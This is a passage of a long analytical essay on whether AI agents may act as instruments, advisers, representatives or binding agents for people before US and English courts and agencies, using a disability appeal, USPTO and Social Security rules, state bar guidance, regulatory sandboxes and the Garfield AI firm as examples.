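# Which formal roles AI agents may hold when acting for people before courts, agencies and employers

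## What it means to act for someone before an institution

To act for someone before an institution is to take a step in that person's affairs, such as filing a claim or speaking at a hearing, which the institution treats as the person's own. The institution may be a court, tribunal, public agency or employer, and it receives the act and decides whether to accept it. The represented person, called the principal in agency law (the law on acting through others), gains or loses by the step. Relatives, friends, union officials and lawyers have done this work for centuries, and legislators and judges wrote nearly all the rules about it with humans in mind.

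AI agents now do some of the same work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes steps towards a goal, such as filing, emailing or calling, with limited human direction. In law, "agent" has a narrower meaning, roughly someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, so an AI agent may or may not be an agent in the legal sense.

### The roles, in order of power

A helper needs two separate permissions. The represented person gives the helper authority to act for them and sets its limits and duration. The institution decides whether to deal with the helper. In the United States, for instance, a power of attorney (a signed grant of authority) may let a man sell his sister's house, but it generally will not let him argue her lawsuit in court unless he is a lawyer.

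| Role | What it permits | Consent it needs | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Helps a person do their own act, with no role or standing of its own (a pen, a search engine) | None beyond the person's decision to use it | The person who uses it |
| Messenger or form-filler | Carries papers, or writes down what the person dictates, without choosing the content | A plain request | The person, for the content; the messenger, for losing or altering it |
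| Lay helper | Assists with a case without a licence: sorts papers, explains procedure, sits alongside. Does not formally speak or sign | Informal agreement, plus a signed release before the institution will share the file | Mostly the person |
| Adviser | Tells the person how the law applies to their own facts and what to do about it | An agreement to advise; often the adviser needs a licence too | The adviser, for careless advice, though the person lives with the outcome |
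| Lay advocate | Presents the case without being a lawyer | The person's agreement and the institution's permission | The advocate, who can lose that permission; the person bears the result |
| Authorised representative | Runs the case before the institution: submits evidence, receives notices, argues | A formal appointment, which the person can revoke | The representative, under rules of conduct; the person bears the result |
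| Agent who can bind the person | Makes commitments the person must honour, such as accepting a settlement | A grant of authority wide enough to cover the commitment | The person, towards the other side; the agent, towards the person, for exceeding the authority |
| Guardian or other substitute decision-maker | Decides in the person's place | None at the time: a court order, or a lasting power of attorney that the person signed while still able to | The guardian, usually to a court |

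The order of these roles is approximate. An adviser might never speak to the institution but ranks above the lay helper because people tend to follow their advisers' recommendations. A lay advocate can argue a case without having the power to settle it.

Most difficulties arise in distinguishing helping someone from representing them. In *Representation, Calibrated*, a 2026 study of fifteen US federal agencies, Widman counts three things as assistance: explaining a process, describing someone's rights in general terms, and sometimes helping with a benefits application. Preparing someone for a hearing, going with them, or telling them how the rules apply to their case goes beyond assistance. Widman calls the border "somewhat blurry", and agencies draw it in different places. The Department of Veterans Affairs treats helping a veteran prepare a claim as practice before the department. The Social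 Security Administration, which pays US disability benefits, lets friends and relatives interpret, file forms and drive claimants to its offices without being appointed as representatives, according to *Representation of Claimants* (2024), a chapter of its staff manual.

Institutions differ just as much in what they require a representative to prove. A patent agent must have a technical degree and pass the Patent Office's examination. The Department of the Interior, where family members and company officers may appear, has no certification process and treats a representative's signature on a filing as a statement that he or she is entitled to appear. Federal employees who bring discrimination complaints before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may choose anyone to represent them. Widman found that disbarred lawyers have sometimes served in that role, and that the Commission hardly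 ever uses its power to remove a representative.

### Why institutions restrict the higher roles

The represented person has the most to lose. A missed deadline can end a claim, and a careless helper can disclose medical records or take a fee for nothing. Widman's interviewees described unqualified operators who sought accreditation and others who worked outside the system, filling the gap when agencies fell behind in accrediting honest applicants. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Model Rules of Representative Conduct* (2024), a template that the federal advisory body's working group wrote for agencies to adopt, therefore lets an adjudicator consider a non-lawyer's knowledge, experience, training and relationship to the represented person. The adjudicator may also consider criminal convictions and any sign that the representative will not act in the person's interests.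 The template still favours the person's own choice, and adjudicators are meant to reject a representative only if something suggests that he or she will fall short.

Opponents need protection too, since answering a baseless claim costs money even when the claim fails. An employer facing a former worker's complaint wants to know that whoever makes the allegations for the worker has some duty to tell the truth. The model rules therefore cover candour, delay and the improper starting of proceedings, and they bind both lawyers and non-lawyers.

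A judge who suspects that a document is false wants a responsible person, meaning a human being or firm that the institution can question, sanction or hold liable. Social Security, Veterans Affairs and the Internal Revenue Service each have an office that oversees representatives and can suspend or exclude them. That threat works on people who want to keep appearing there, but its effect on software is much less obvious.

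However, restricting who may represent others can hurt people who are left without help. The Administrative Conference found in 1986 that people without help were less likely to succeed in high-volume benefits agencies and took up more of the agencies' time. According to figures Widman cites, lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals succeeded in 42.1 per cent of their cases in 2022, accredited non-lawyer claims agents in 34.6 per cent, and veterans with no representative in 29.2 per cent. Lawyers can pick stronger cases, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of representation, but I would be surprised if there were none.

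### Unauthorised practice, and people who represent themselves

Unauthorised practice of law means doing work reserved for licensed lawyers, such as advising or representing others, without a licence. Each American state sets its own definition, but most include appearing in court for someone else, drafting legal documents for them, and applying the law to their particular facts. In many states it is a crime. Giving general information is usually allowed, so a website can explain what a disability hearing is, but an unlicensed person who tells a claimant which argument to make at her hearing may be breaking the law.

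The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US federal agencies work, lets them admit qualified representatives who are not lawyers. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state could not forbid patent work that federal law allowed a non-lawyer to do. The prohibition in England and Wales is narrower. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, including conducting litigation and speaking in court for another person. Ordinary legal advice is not on the list, although separate rules cover some fields, such as immigration.

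The main exception is for people who act for themselves. A self-represented litigant, a party who conducts their own case without a lawyer, may draft, sign, file and argue everything in it. A US statute with origins in 1789 guarantees this right in the federal courts. The exception covers only the litigant's own acts, not those of a neighbour who writes the brief for them.

If an AI agent is only an instrument, whatever it drafts is the litigant's own work and the exception covers it. If the drafting is really the work of somebody else, such as the company that runs the system, the exception does not apply. Existing definitions do not settle the question. Widman reserves "self-representation" for people with no help from any other person, while others still call a claimant self-represented when a relative speaks for them. Read literally, Widman's definition would treat a claimant as entirely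 self-represented if they had a very capable AI agent but no human helper.

### A disability appeal, step by step

Suppose Social Security turns down a warehouse worker's claim for disability benefits, and she asks an AI agent to handle the appeal. She can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by the agency's Appeals Council, and then sue in federal court. The agency has no lawyer on its side until the case reaches court. The administrative law judge may take an active part, for example by ordering a medical examination or hearing from an expert on what jobs she could still do. Most people make their first application alone, but Widman reports that at the Appeals Council stage in 2023, roughly 70 per cent had a lawyer, 10 per cent had a non-lawyer representative and 20 per cent had nobody.

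"Handle the appeal" sounds like one job. It is at least eight.

| Step | Role it calls for | What would change the role |
|---|---|---|
| Gather medical records | Messenger, with her signed release | Choosing which records to leave out is an adviser's or representative's decision |
| Advise on whether and how to appeal | Adviser | Explaining only the deadlines and stages is lay help |
| Draft the grounds of appeal | Form-filler, if she supplies the reasons | Choosing the arguments is an adviser's work |
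| Sign | Instrument, if she reads the form and decides to sign it | Signing on its own judgment would take an authorised representative, where the agency accepts a representative's signature at all |
| File | Messenger | Deciding whether to file is for her or someone with authority to decide |
| Telephone the agency | Messenger, for a date or a blank form | Discussing her file needs her consent; arguing her case needs an authorised representative |
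| Speak at the hearing | Authorised representative (in some other tribunals, a lay advocate) | Describing her pain is evidence, and that has to come from her or another witness |
| Accept an offer | Agent who can bind her | Passing on the offer and returning her answer is a messenger's work |

Benefits appeals seldom settle the way lawsuits do, but a judge may indicate that the claim would succeed if the claimant accepted a later start date for her disability. Agreeing could win the case but cost her months of back payments. Under the model rules, her representative must follow her decision on a matter like this, although she may authorise a particular step in advance and later withdraw that authorisation.

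The roles can also change in the middle of a task. A phone call to ask for a hearing date can turn, one question later, into a discussion of why the person being helped missed a medical appointment. A human friend would probably notice the change and hand over the phone, and an AI agent also needs a way to stop at that point.

### What personal agents could do in late 2026

Products that cost $20 a month or less could already take several of these steps. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), which reported their release to $20 subscribers and to users in the United Kingdom. They can also sign in to websites with a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). An agency that checks only a password might not be able to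 tell such a visit from the claimant's own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot starting a refund request once the user approves, which is similar to starting an appeal.

Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to a Meta blog post quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). In November, Muse began telephoning US businesses, including insurers, for paying subscribers (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Meta's AI chief also said Muse could take over calls to the DMV, the state office that issues driving licences (Сизов, 2026, *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США*). The DMV is a public agency, so calling a benefits office would be a small further step. The technology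 chief of the insurer Guardian Life had already warned in October that AI agents were calling insurers (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*).

Google's Gemini discloses at the start of a call that it is an AI, and businesses can opt out of its calls, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Grok Bot waits on hold and negotiates bills, but its terms leave the user legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Those terms treat Grok Bot as an instrument, no matter how much it decides on its own during a call.

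Refusing the calls may not be simple either. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether a British service might have to accept a call from Muse as a reasonable adjustment, a change that equality law can require for a disabled person. Loosemore expects the question to get "so messy", and the warehouse worker is the sort of person who might raise it.

There are four main positions on how high in the order of roles an AI system may go. The first is that only a human may hold a role, so an AI system is an instrument whatever it does. The second is that an AI system may do a representative's work as long as a licensed person or firm answers for it. The third is that an AI system should be allowed to serve as a lay helper without a licence. The fourth is that a person's consent can make an AI system their agent, with power to commit them within the authority they gave.

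## First position: only a human being may hold the role

People who hold the strictest of the four views think an AI system is only ever an instrument. Their argument is about what a representative owes the institution, not how well AI systems do the work, so it would apply equally to an AI agent that drafted better appeals than most lawyers.

### What a representative owes

Anyone who presents a paper to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) certifies that what they state from their own knowledge is true, that they believe the rest, and that they first made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The regulation behind this certificate has the same substance as Rule 11(b), which governs filings in federal civil cases. The certificate is useful in large part because a person who knowingly lies risks prosecution. The USPTO (2024) explained in guidance on AI tools that the duty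 of candour lets the office accept some statements without investigating them. If nobody could be punished for a false certificate, examiners would have to check far more for themselves.

Candour requires the people behind a patent application to tell the patent office what they know that could count against the patent. It also requires a party who discovers that an earlier statement was wrong to correct it promptly. The office considers that those people cannot hand the duty of disclosure to another person or to a computer system.

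A representative must also be available for questioning and punishment. A federal appeals court suspended Mike Singh Sethi, an immigration lawyer, for six months in June 2026 after he submitted a brief containing material invented by an AI system and made false statements to the court about his use of AI. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) extended the suspension to the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. The AI system had no licence to suspend and could not have been prosecuted.

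An AI agent could perform each duty in a limited way. It can attach a certificate, answer a judge's questions at any hour and produce a log of what it did, and an agency can block it. But blocking an agent might have less effect than suspending a lawyer, who has only one career, because the agent might return the next day as a fresh copy, a new version or a product with another name.

The Illinois Supreme Court had a similar worry in 1841. John Smith senior had sued a man named Robb, and the petition carried Smith's name followed by the words "by Thomas Morgan, agent". Robb asked the trial court to dismiss the case because neither Smith nor an attorney had signed the petition, but it refused. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robb v. Smith*, in an opinion by Justice Scates. The court reasoned that litigants often cannot judge the skill of people who offer to manage their affairs,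 and that the legislature had restricted practice to protect them. The court could also strike a misbehaving attorney's name from the roll, but that power would mean little if he could keep working as somebody's "agent". An Illinois court later relied on the decision when it refused to let a husband act as his wife's attorney, and judges were still citing it more than 150 years later, in *Downtown Disposal Services v. City of Chicago*.

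### Social Security: a registered individual

To represent a claimant before the Social Security Administration (SSA), someone must first register with the agency and receive a Representative Identification Number (RepID). The representative and claimant must then complete Form SSA-1696, the only form the agency has accepted for this purpose since December 2024. The form must include the claimant's name and Social Security number, the representative's name and RepID, any certifications the representative has to make, and both signatures. The agency rejects the form if the representative has not signed it, even if the claimant has.

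The claimant also chooses which cases the appointment covers, and staff may not extend it to other cases. In the agency's training example, Peggy appoints James to handle an appeal about one kind of benefit and later makes a disability claim under a different programme. Staff will talk to James only about the appeal.

A non-lawyer does not need a degree to be appointed. Under the agency's regulations, he or she must be generally known to have a good character and reputation, be capable of giving the claimant valuable help, and not be suspended, disqualified or legally barred from acting. The agency requires an examination only for non-lawyers who want it to pay their fees directly out of the claimant's back payments.

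The Social Security Administration (SSA) does not accept law firms as representatives. Its *Appointing a Representative* (2024), part of the manual for its hearing offices, requires staff who receive a form naming only a firm to treat the appointment as invalid, destroy the form and notify the claimant. If someone at the firm has entered their own RepID and signed, the agency recognises that individual instead. After a court case involving the law firm Marasco & Nesselbush, the agency began letting representatives assign their fees to a firm, so a firm may now collect the fee even though its employee holds the appointment. Social Security News' *New POMS Section On Relations With Attorneys* (2026) reported that the agency repeated the ban on appointing entities when it amended its manual in March 2026.

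The agency makes one exception to the paperwork, accepting a letter in place of the form when an official of a foreign embassy or consulate writes on behalf of a claimant abroad. Even then, it treats the official, not the embassy, as the representative.

The exemption for general help, such as filing forms, does not cover a helper who wants to speak for the claimant or open the electronic file. A relative who only wants information needs the claimant's signed consent on another form. The agency wrote the exemption for "family members, friends, or other individuals", which does not describe an AI agent. This hardly matters under the first position, which treats the agent as the claimant's instrument, because an instrument needs no exemption.

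### The patent office: a human signature

USPTO guidance that took effect on 11 April 2024 allows applicants and lawyers to draft as much as they like with AI tools. They have no general duty to disclose their use of AI, but they must do so if the office asks or if the AI system's part in the work bears on whether the invention qualifies for a patent.

Nearly every paper needs a person's signature, and that person must enter it themselves. A lawyer cannot have a secretary or an AI tool type the lawyer's name. The signer must also have read the paper, since trusting the tool to be accurate does not count as a reasonable inquiry. For example, applicants give examiners a list of earlier patents and publications that may bear on their invention. An AI tool could fill that list with hundreds of entries in minutes, but the person who signs it certifies that they have reviewed every item. They are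 also supposed to remove the clearly irrelevant ones so as not to overwhelm the examiner.

The office likewise gives accounts only to natural persons (human beings), because anyone who opens one must personally agree to the terms of use. Lawyers can sponsor accounts for their support staff, but not for AI tools. The office also does not count an AI system as a "user" who may file or view documents. A person may still use software to help with a filing, but is responsible if the software opens records the person has no right to see.

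By its own terms, the guidance is not binding law, and its force comes from the regulations it interprets, including those on signatures and certification. It still stands in December 2026, and USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* lists it among current documents. In November 2025 the office withdrew a separate February 2024 document about who counts as an inventor, according to USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025). A few passages about inventors in the April guidance rely on that document and are therefore out of date, but the passages on signatures and accounts have a different legal basis.

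The two agencies have somewhat different requirements for a signature. Social Security looks at whether the named person intends to be bound, so it accepts a representative's rubber stamp on the appointment form unless staff have reason to doubt that he or she meant to accept the appointment. The patent office also requires the named person to type the signature personally. A signature typed by an AI agent on clear instructions from its user would fail there even if nobody doubted the user's intention.

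### The model rules: "an individual"

The final version of the model rules from the Administrative Conference of the United States, like the drafts, defines a representative as "an individual appearing in an adjudication on behalf of a participant". The drafters could have used "person", which they defined to include entities as well as individuals, but they did not. They also defined both "lawyer" and "nonlawyer" as individuals, which leaves no category for an AI system.

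Drafters who limited a role to an "individual" were probably trying to exclude firms and charities, but a court would very likely read the word to exclude AI systems too. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, so an applicant could not name an AI system as an inventor.

Under the model rules, an agency may accredit an organisation, such as a religious or social service charity that charges only nominal fees. The organisation then designates its members as representatives. This moves some of the vetting from the agency to the organisation, but the representative who appears is still a human being.

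One comment in the rules leaves more room for AI than the definition suggests. It allows an adjudicator deciding whether a non-lawyer knows enough to count access to support that supplies the missing expertise, provided that the person has proper training. The drafters may have had a supervising lawyer in mind, but the comment, read naturally, could also cover a trained volunteer who holds the role and relies on an AI system for much of the legal knowledge.

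### Objections and replies

Social Security's exclusion of law firms complicates the first position. A client can sue a firm, a court can fine it, and a regulator can often close it down, so an inability to punish firms cannot be the whole reason for excluding them. The rule gives the agency a named individual to deal with. It does little to ensure competence, since a claimant can appoint an uncle with no experience but not a firm that has handled thousands of hearings. Social Security News, a blog written from the practitioners' side, complains that the ban causes severe problems for firms that represent claimants.

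Defenders can reply that the rule is meant to secure accountability rather than competence. With a named individual, the agency knows whom to send notices to and whose record to check, and a partner cannot blame a mistake on an associate who has since left. A suspension also still applies when the individual changes firms. This is a fair reason to require a human name on the form, but it does not show that the named person has to do the work. The agency already accepts that paralegals and legal assistants do much of it.

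A more damaging objection is that a signature can hide that nobody read the document. Michael Bartholomew, a Utah lawyer, was the attorney of record on more than 10,000 trademark documents between October 2019 and January 2025, or at least seven per working day. USPTO's *In the Matter of Michael L. Bartholomew* (2026) reports that investigators found at least 75 documents on which someone else had entered his signature. The filings came from accounts he had sponsored for six assistants. The office had emailed a receipt for each filing, with a copy of the document and a request to read it carefully. Bartholomew said he had never knowingly let anyone sign for him, but admitted that he had reviewed the receipts inadequately or not at all, and that his review of documents for clients referred by foreign agencies had sometimes been inadequate. The office publicly reprimanded him and put him on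 probation for twelve months, during which he must search the trademark database for filings in his name.

The case involved no AI system, but it shows how a signature requirement can go wrong. Since 2019, foreign trademark applicants have needed an American lawyer, partly because the office wanted more accurate filings and fewer improper signatures. Agencies in China and Hong Kong then sent Bartholomew large numbers of clients who needed an American lawyer. The rule seems to have created demand for American signatures as well as for American legal judgment. The order also lists more than sixty other practitioners whom the office had disciplined over signatures, supervision, shared accounts or inadequate inquiry.

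AI tools strengthen the temptation to skip checking a document, because checking it can now take much longer than producing it. Brian Mitchell, a registered patent attorney, used AI to prepare a chart proposing how a court should interpret a patent's terms. He had one AI tool draft the interpretations and a second review them (Kline, 2026, *In re Mitchell*). Wrong citations still reached the court, including some to the patent's own record, which a human reader could have opened and checked.

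Supporters of this position can reply that both men were held responsible. Mitchell corrected the errors within a day, and the court imposed no sanction. The patent office still publicly reprimanded him in July 2026 for failing to verify the AI system's output, according to IP Update's *Hallucinated help*. The office had a case against Bartholomew only because it treats a signature as a personal act that nobody can delegate. Without that rule, he could have blamed his assistants, and Mitchell could have blamed his second AI tool.

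The reply succeeds as a defence of accountability but is much weaker as a defence of quality, because the punishment comes after the mistake and may do little for the client. An improper signature can put a trademark registration at risk even if the client did nothing wrong. Agencies could make signatures a more meaningful safeguard, for instance by counting how many papers each person signs in a day and questioning implausible totals. The trademark office could have done this with Bartholomew, whose totals were in its own database.

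A further difficulty is that institutions often reject human beings too. Thomas Morgan could have been questioned in 1841, but the Illinois court rejected his signature because he was not on the roll of attorneys. A final rule from the US patent office (USPTO, 2026) requires patent applicants and owners who live outside the United States to have a registered practitioner, where previously they could act and sign for themselves. A foreign applicant can still secure a filing date alone, but the office will not enter later papers without the practitioner's signature. One reason the USPTO gave was that it could better enforce its rules and respond to false certifications and fraud. It can discipline registered practitioners, while an applicant abroad has much less to fear from it.

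The office had some reason for concern. It has terminated more than 3,800 patent applications for rule violations since the start of the 2025 financial year, according to USPTO's *Mitigating fraud and misrepresentations in patent proceedings*. A single order in April 2026 ended proceedings in more than 400 applications because of unauthorised representatives. Applicants are bound by what their representatives file, so some who had not meant to cheat also lost their applications because of whom they hired.

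Defenders of the first position can accept all this and say that being human is necessary but not sufficient. That reply is consistent and matches the rules in force, but it weakens their argument. If the patent office needs someone it can discipline, that person must be responsible for the paper but need not have written it. A licensed lawyer who supervises an AI system might meet that need.

### The disability appeal under these rules

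If the warehouse worker names her AI agent on Form SSA-1696, the appointment fails because the agent has no RepID and cannot sign as a registered individual. If she names the company that runs the agent, the appointment fails for the same reason that a law firm's would. An employee of the company could register, enter their own RepID and sign. The employee would then be validly appointed and would owe the agency all the duties of a representative, including for work that the AI agent did.

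On the strict view, she can get a lot done without appointing anyone, because whatever the agent gathers, drafts or fills in counts as her own work. If the agent invents a clinic visit and she signs the form without noticing, the false statement goes to the agency under her name, and she will have to explain it. This protects institutions well, but it means a sick woman with no legal training must check a fluent document that she asked for because she could not write it herself.

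Without a representative, she must also speak for herself when a phone call turns to her file, and argue her own case at the hearing, perhaps from notes the agent has prepared. Her other option is to appoint her nephew. He registers, they both sign the form, and he relies on the AI agent for the law, the draft and a list of likely questions. Social Security would ask whether he has a good reputation and can give her valuable help, which he probably can with the agent's assistance. He might never represent anyone else, so the threat of suspension will not worry him much. The agency would have his name, his RepID and his signature, but the judge would have to find out at the hearing how much of the case he understood.

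## Second position: a licensed person or firm must answer for the AI system

Supporters of the second position would let an AI agent research, draft, write to the other side and prepare the case, provided that a licensed lawyer or a regulated firm answers for the result. They would treat the agent much as law firms treat junior staff, where a partner routinely signs documents that a paralegal drafted from facts a trainee collected. The AI agent still holds no role of its own. The main change from the strict view is that a professional with a licence and insurance checks the work, so a sick claimant no longer has to check a document she could not have written herself.

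The argument for this position is that judges and clients need someone to answer for mistakes. A judge can hold a lawyer responsible whether a junior colleague or a machine made the mistake, and a client needs someone to sue who can pay. A lawyer is also more likely than most clients to catch the mistake before it does any damage. The lawyer doesn't have to do the work personally but does have to check it properly, and people who now go without a lawyer benefit only if they can afford the checked work.

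American bar associations have mostly written about individual lawyers who use AI. Arizona, Utah, Washington and England have gone further in regulating firms.

### What a lawyer may hand over

The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, has drafted an advisory opinion on AI agents in legal practice. According to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026), the draft says an AI agent should never take a deposition (question a witness under oath before trial), negotiate a claim or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Lawyers should disclose when a client is talking to an AI program or when an AI agent is recording a conversation between lawyer and client. They should also warn clients that chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged (protected from disclosure).

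The drafters also worry about tasks that sound harmless. Their example is an AI system that manages a lawyer's calendar and directs other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and propose agendas. A lawyer who thought of it as just a calendar tool would have a confidentiality problem at nearly every step.

The opinion has no effect yet. The Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably hold the final vote in the spring.

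Meta's Muse already telephones insurers and negotiates for its users. Under the ban on negotiating, a Florida driver could have her own AI agent negotiate over a damaged car, but her lawyer could not use one for the same call. That difference is odd, but it may be justified because lawyers owe duties that drivers do not. How much an AI agent may do for a lawyer also depends on how broadly lawyers read the words about judgment. Choosing which medical records to send to an insurer takes judgment, and if an AI agent may not do that, it may do little beyond clerical work.

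New York is further along. On 31 October, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One stated aim is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands", as Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*. The association wrote a separate guideline for AI agents, which it calls "systems authorized to act". Another guideline covers the supervision of non-lawyers, vendors and automated systems together, which fits the comparison with paralegals. A third covers public-facing AI systems and the unauthorised practice of law.

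New York's document is guidance and does not amend the state's conduct rules, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*. Florida's would also be advisory. The binding rules in both states focus on what lawyers submit to the court. In Florida, a lawyer who signs a pleading now represents that they have verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*. New York's courts adopted their own rule in June 2026. The New York State Bar Association has warned litigators that a single AI-generated falsehood in a filing can now lead to sanctions, an order to pay fees or disciplinary action.

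The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), revised after the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to address AI agents, sets out in more detail how supervision should work. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for them on its own. They also must not let it communicate legal advice or act as a representative without meaningful supervision and review, which leaves room for it to do much of that work with supervision. The more freedom a lawyer gives the system, the stronger the controls must be. Lawyers must also reassess it periodically, because an update can change what it does.

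The California committee considers catching invented citations only a small part of supervising an AI agent. A lawyer must keep control of strategy, which an agent can influence without anyone noticing, for example by deciding which issue to pursue first. The lawyer must also limit what the agent can open, because giving it standing access to the firm's email and client files risks exposing one client's secrets in another client's case.

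### Licensing the firm: Arizona, Utah and Washington

Rule 5.4, a conduct rule in nearly every American state, is another obstacle for companies that want to sell legal help through AI. It bars non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing legal fees with lawyers, but technology companies usually need outside investors, who want a share of the profits.

Arizona's Supreme Court abolished the rule from 2021. A business with non-lawyer owners must now apply for a licence, go through extensive vetting and have a compliance attorney, a lawyer who helps oversee it. The court removed only the restriction on ownership and fees. The business still needs licensed people to do its legal work, so its licence does not in itself allow an AI system to replace them. Arizona hoped the change would make legal services more affordable. A Utah court committee that studied the reform knew of no published figures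 on whether it had given more people access to legal help, according to an interim report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026).

Utah relaxed more of its rules in August 2020, when it opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised pilot in which approved companies and non-profits can depart from both the ownership rule and the usual limits on who may practise law. The pilot's office vets applicants, collects data on their services, conducts audits and receives complaints. In February 2026, three participants were selling technology-based services with some lawyer involvement. 1Law handled personal injury and other matters, Superlegal reviewed contracts, and Rasa Legal helped people clear their criminal records. Utah had not approved any service that worked without lawyers.

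Researchers at the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System, a centre at the University of Denver, found very few complaints in Utah relative to the number of services delivered. The committee also saw no obvious increase in the risk of harm, but it warned that the data were limited and that nobody collects comparable data on complaints about ordinary lawyers. Complaint counts also leave out clients who never learn that they had a better argument. The low count is weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026 because, in the committee's view, AI systems only became adequate for complex legal tasks in 2025, five years after the pilot began.

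Monitoring took a lot of work. Two staff members ran the pilot in February 2026, under a volunteer committee that met once a month. The state government's separate AI office had five people, at least one with machine learning expertise, to oversee three companies. Some businesses from outside Utah had used their place in the pilot mainly for marketing.

The committee was therefore considering requiring registration and regular reporting instead of extensive vetting, and capping non-lawyer ownership at 49 per cent. It was also discussing whether to exempt some unlicensed AI tools from the rules on practising law. The pilot is due to end in autumn 2027.

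In December 2024, Washington's Supreme Court ordered a ten-year pilot in which companies and non-profits can ask for temporary exemptions from rules that would otherwise block them, including those on who may practise law. Each applicant must explain how the exemption would affect access to legal services and how it plans to test the effect, as Riley (2024) reported in Law360's *Wash. Justices OK Pilot To Relax Regs For Non-Lawyers*. The state bar recommends applicants to the Practice of Law Board, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision. The bar must also investigate complaints and monitor participants on a seven-year reporting schedule. The ten years begin when the court approves the first participant.

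Applicants must also name a compliance officer and state a clear hypothesis about how their service will widen access, according to *Washington Supreme Court orders 10-year pilot* (2025), an AI-written summary of a talk by a board member. Asking for a hypothesis at the start should help, since Utah's committee was still working out how to measure access more than five years into its pilot. The Washington State Association for Justice, which advocates for consumers and injured people, thought the planned oversight was too weak. It also feared that participants would add unnecessary fees and ask clients to sign away their rights.

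### Garfield AI: a regulated firm built around an AI system

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised a company called Garfield AI as a law firm. Philip Young, a former litigation solicitor, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded the company to deliver its services through an AI system. The SRA could use its ordinary process rather than a pilot because non-lawyers in England have been able to own law firms for more than a decade.

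Garfield recovers debts of up to £10,000, the usual limit for small claims in the county court. Its typical client is a small business whose customer has not paid an invoice. The AI system drafts a polite reminder, then a formal letter threatening legal action, then the claim form. It then guides the client through the procedure until the hearing, where a human has to present the case.

When the SRA announced the authorisation, it said the system may take a step only with the client's approval and may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing precedents. The firm also had to show how it would check the quality of the work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors answer to the regulator for what the system produces, and the firm must carry the same compulsory insurance as any other. A client who loses money because a claim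 form names the wrong company can pursue Garfield much as they would a traditional firm.

Young said at the launch that he would check all of the system's output at first and later check only samples. He could plausibly do that because debt claims are small and similar, and invoices and contracts often prove most of the facts. A case is harder if the customer says the goods were faulty. Under the approval rule, the client then has to decide whether to accept half the money, and may have no idea how a court would see the case.

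Garfield needs its authorisation mainly once a claim goes to court. Sending a reminder or threatening to sue is not a reserved activity in England, so an unlicensed company could sell those letters too.

The same design would be hard to apply to the warehouse worker's disability appeal. Her case depends on medical evidence and on how the agency interprets its own rules, so a ban on proposing legal authorities would hurt her more than it hurts a plumber with an unpaid invoice. Social Security's ban on appointing firms would also apply.

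### Mazur and the limits of delegation

For about six months, it was unclear in English law whether law firms could delegate litigation to unauthorised staff, a much older practice than delegating work to AI systems. Charles Russell Speechlys, a London law firm, hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover about £54,000 it claimed in unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Peter Middleton, the head of commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers, handled the case although he was not authorised to conduct litigation, and the former clients objected.

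In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed many firms because paralegals and legal executives (lawyers who qualify by a different route from solicitors) had been running cases for years, and conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime.

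CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, appealed, and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in March 2026. It held that a solicitor may delegate litigation tasks to unauthorised staff if the solicitor remains responsible for the tasks and properly directs and supervises the work. The solicitor is then legally the person conducting the litigation. The supervision required depends on the circumstances, and routine work needs less.

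The judges were dealing with human employees, but their reasoning extends fairly naturally to software because it depends much more on who keeps responsibility for a task than on the qualifications of whoever performs it. If an AI system prepared and issued a claim under a solicitor's real control, the solicitor would still be conducting the litigation. Under the High Court's approach, a firm would probably have had to show that a solicitor made every important decision and that the system merely assisted, so checking only a sample of the files would have been hard to defend.

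The appeal decision still limits what firms may do. If an AI system decides whom to sue and what to allege, and the solicitor finds out from a monthly summary, the solicitor hardly seems to be directing the work. The firm and its solicitors would also bear the whole risk, because an AI system cannot commit an offence personally, as a paralegal who exceeds their permitted role may.

### Does supervision survive at scale?

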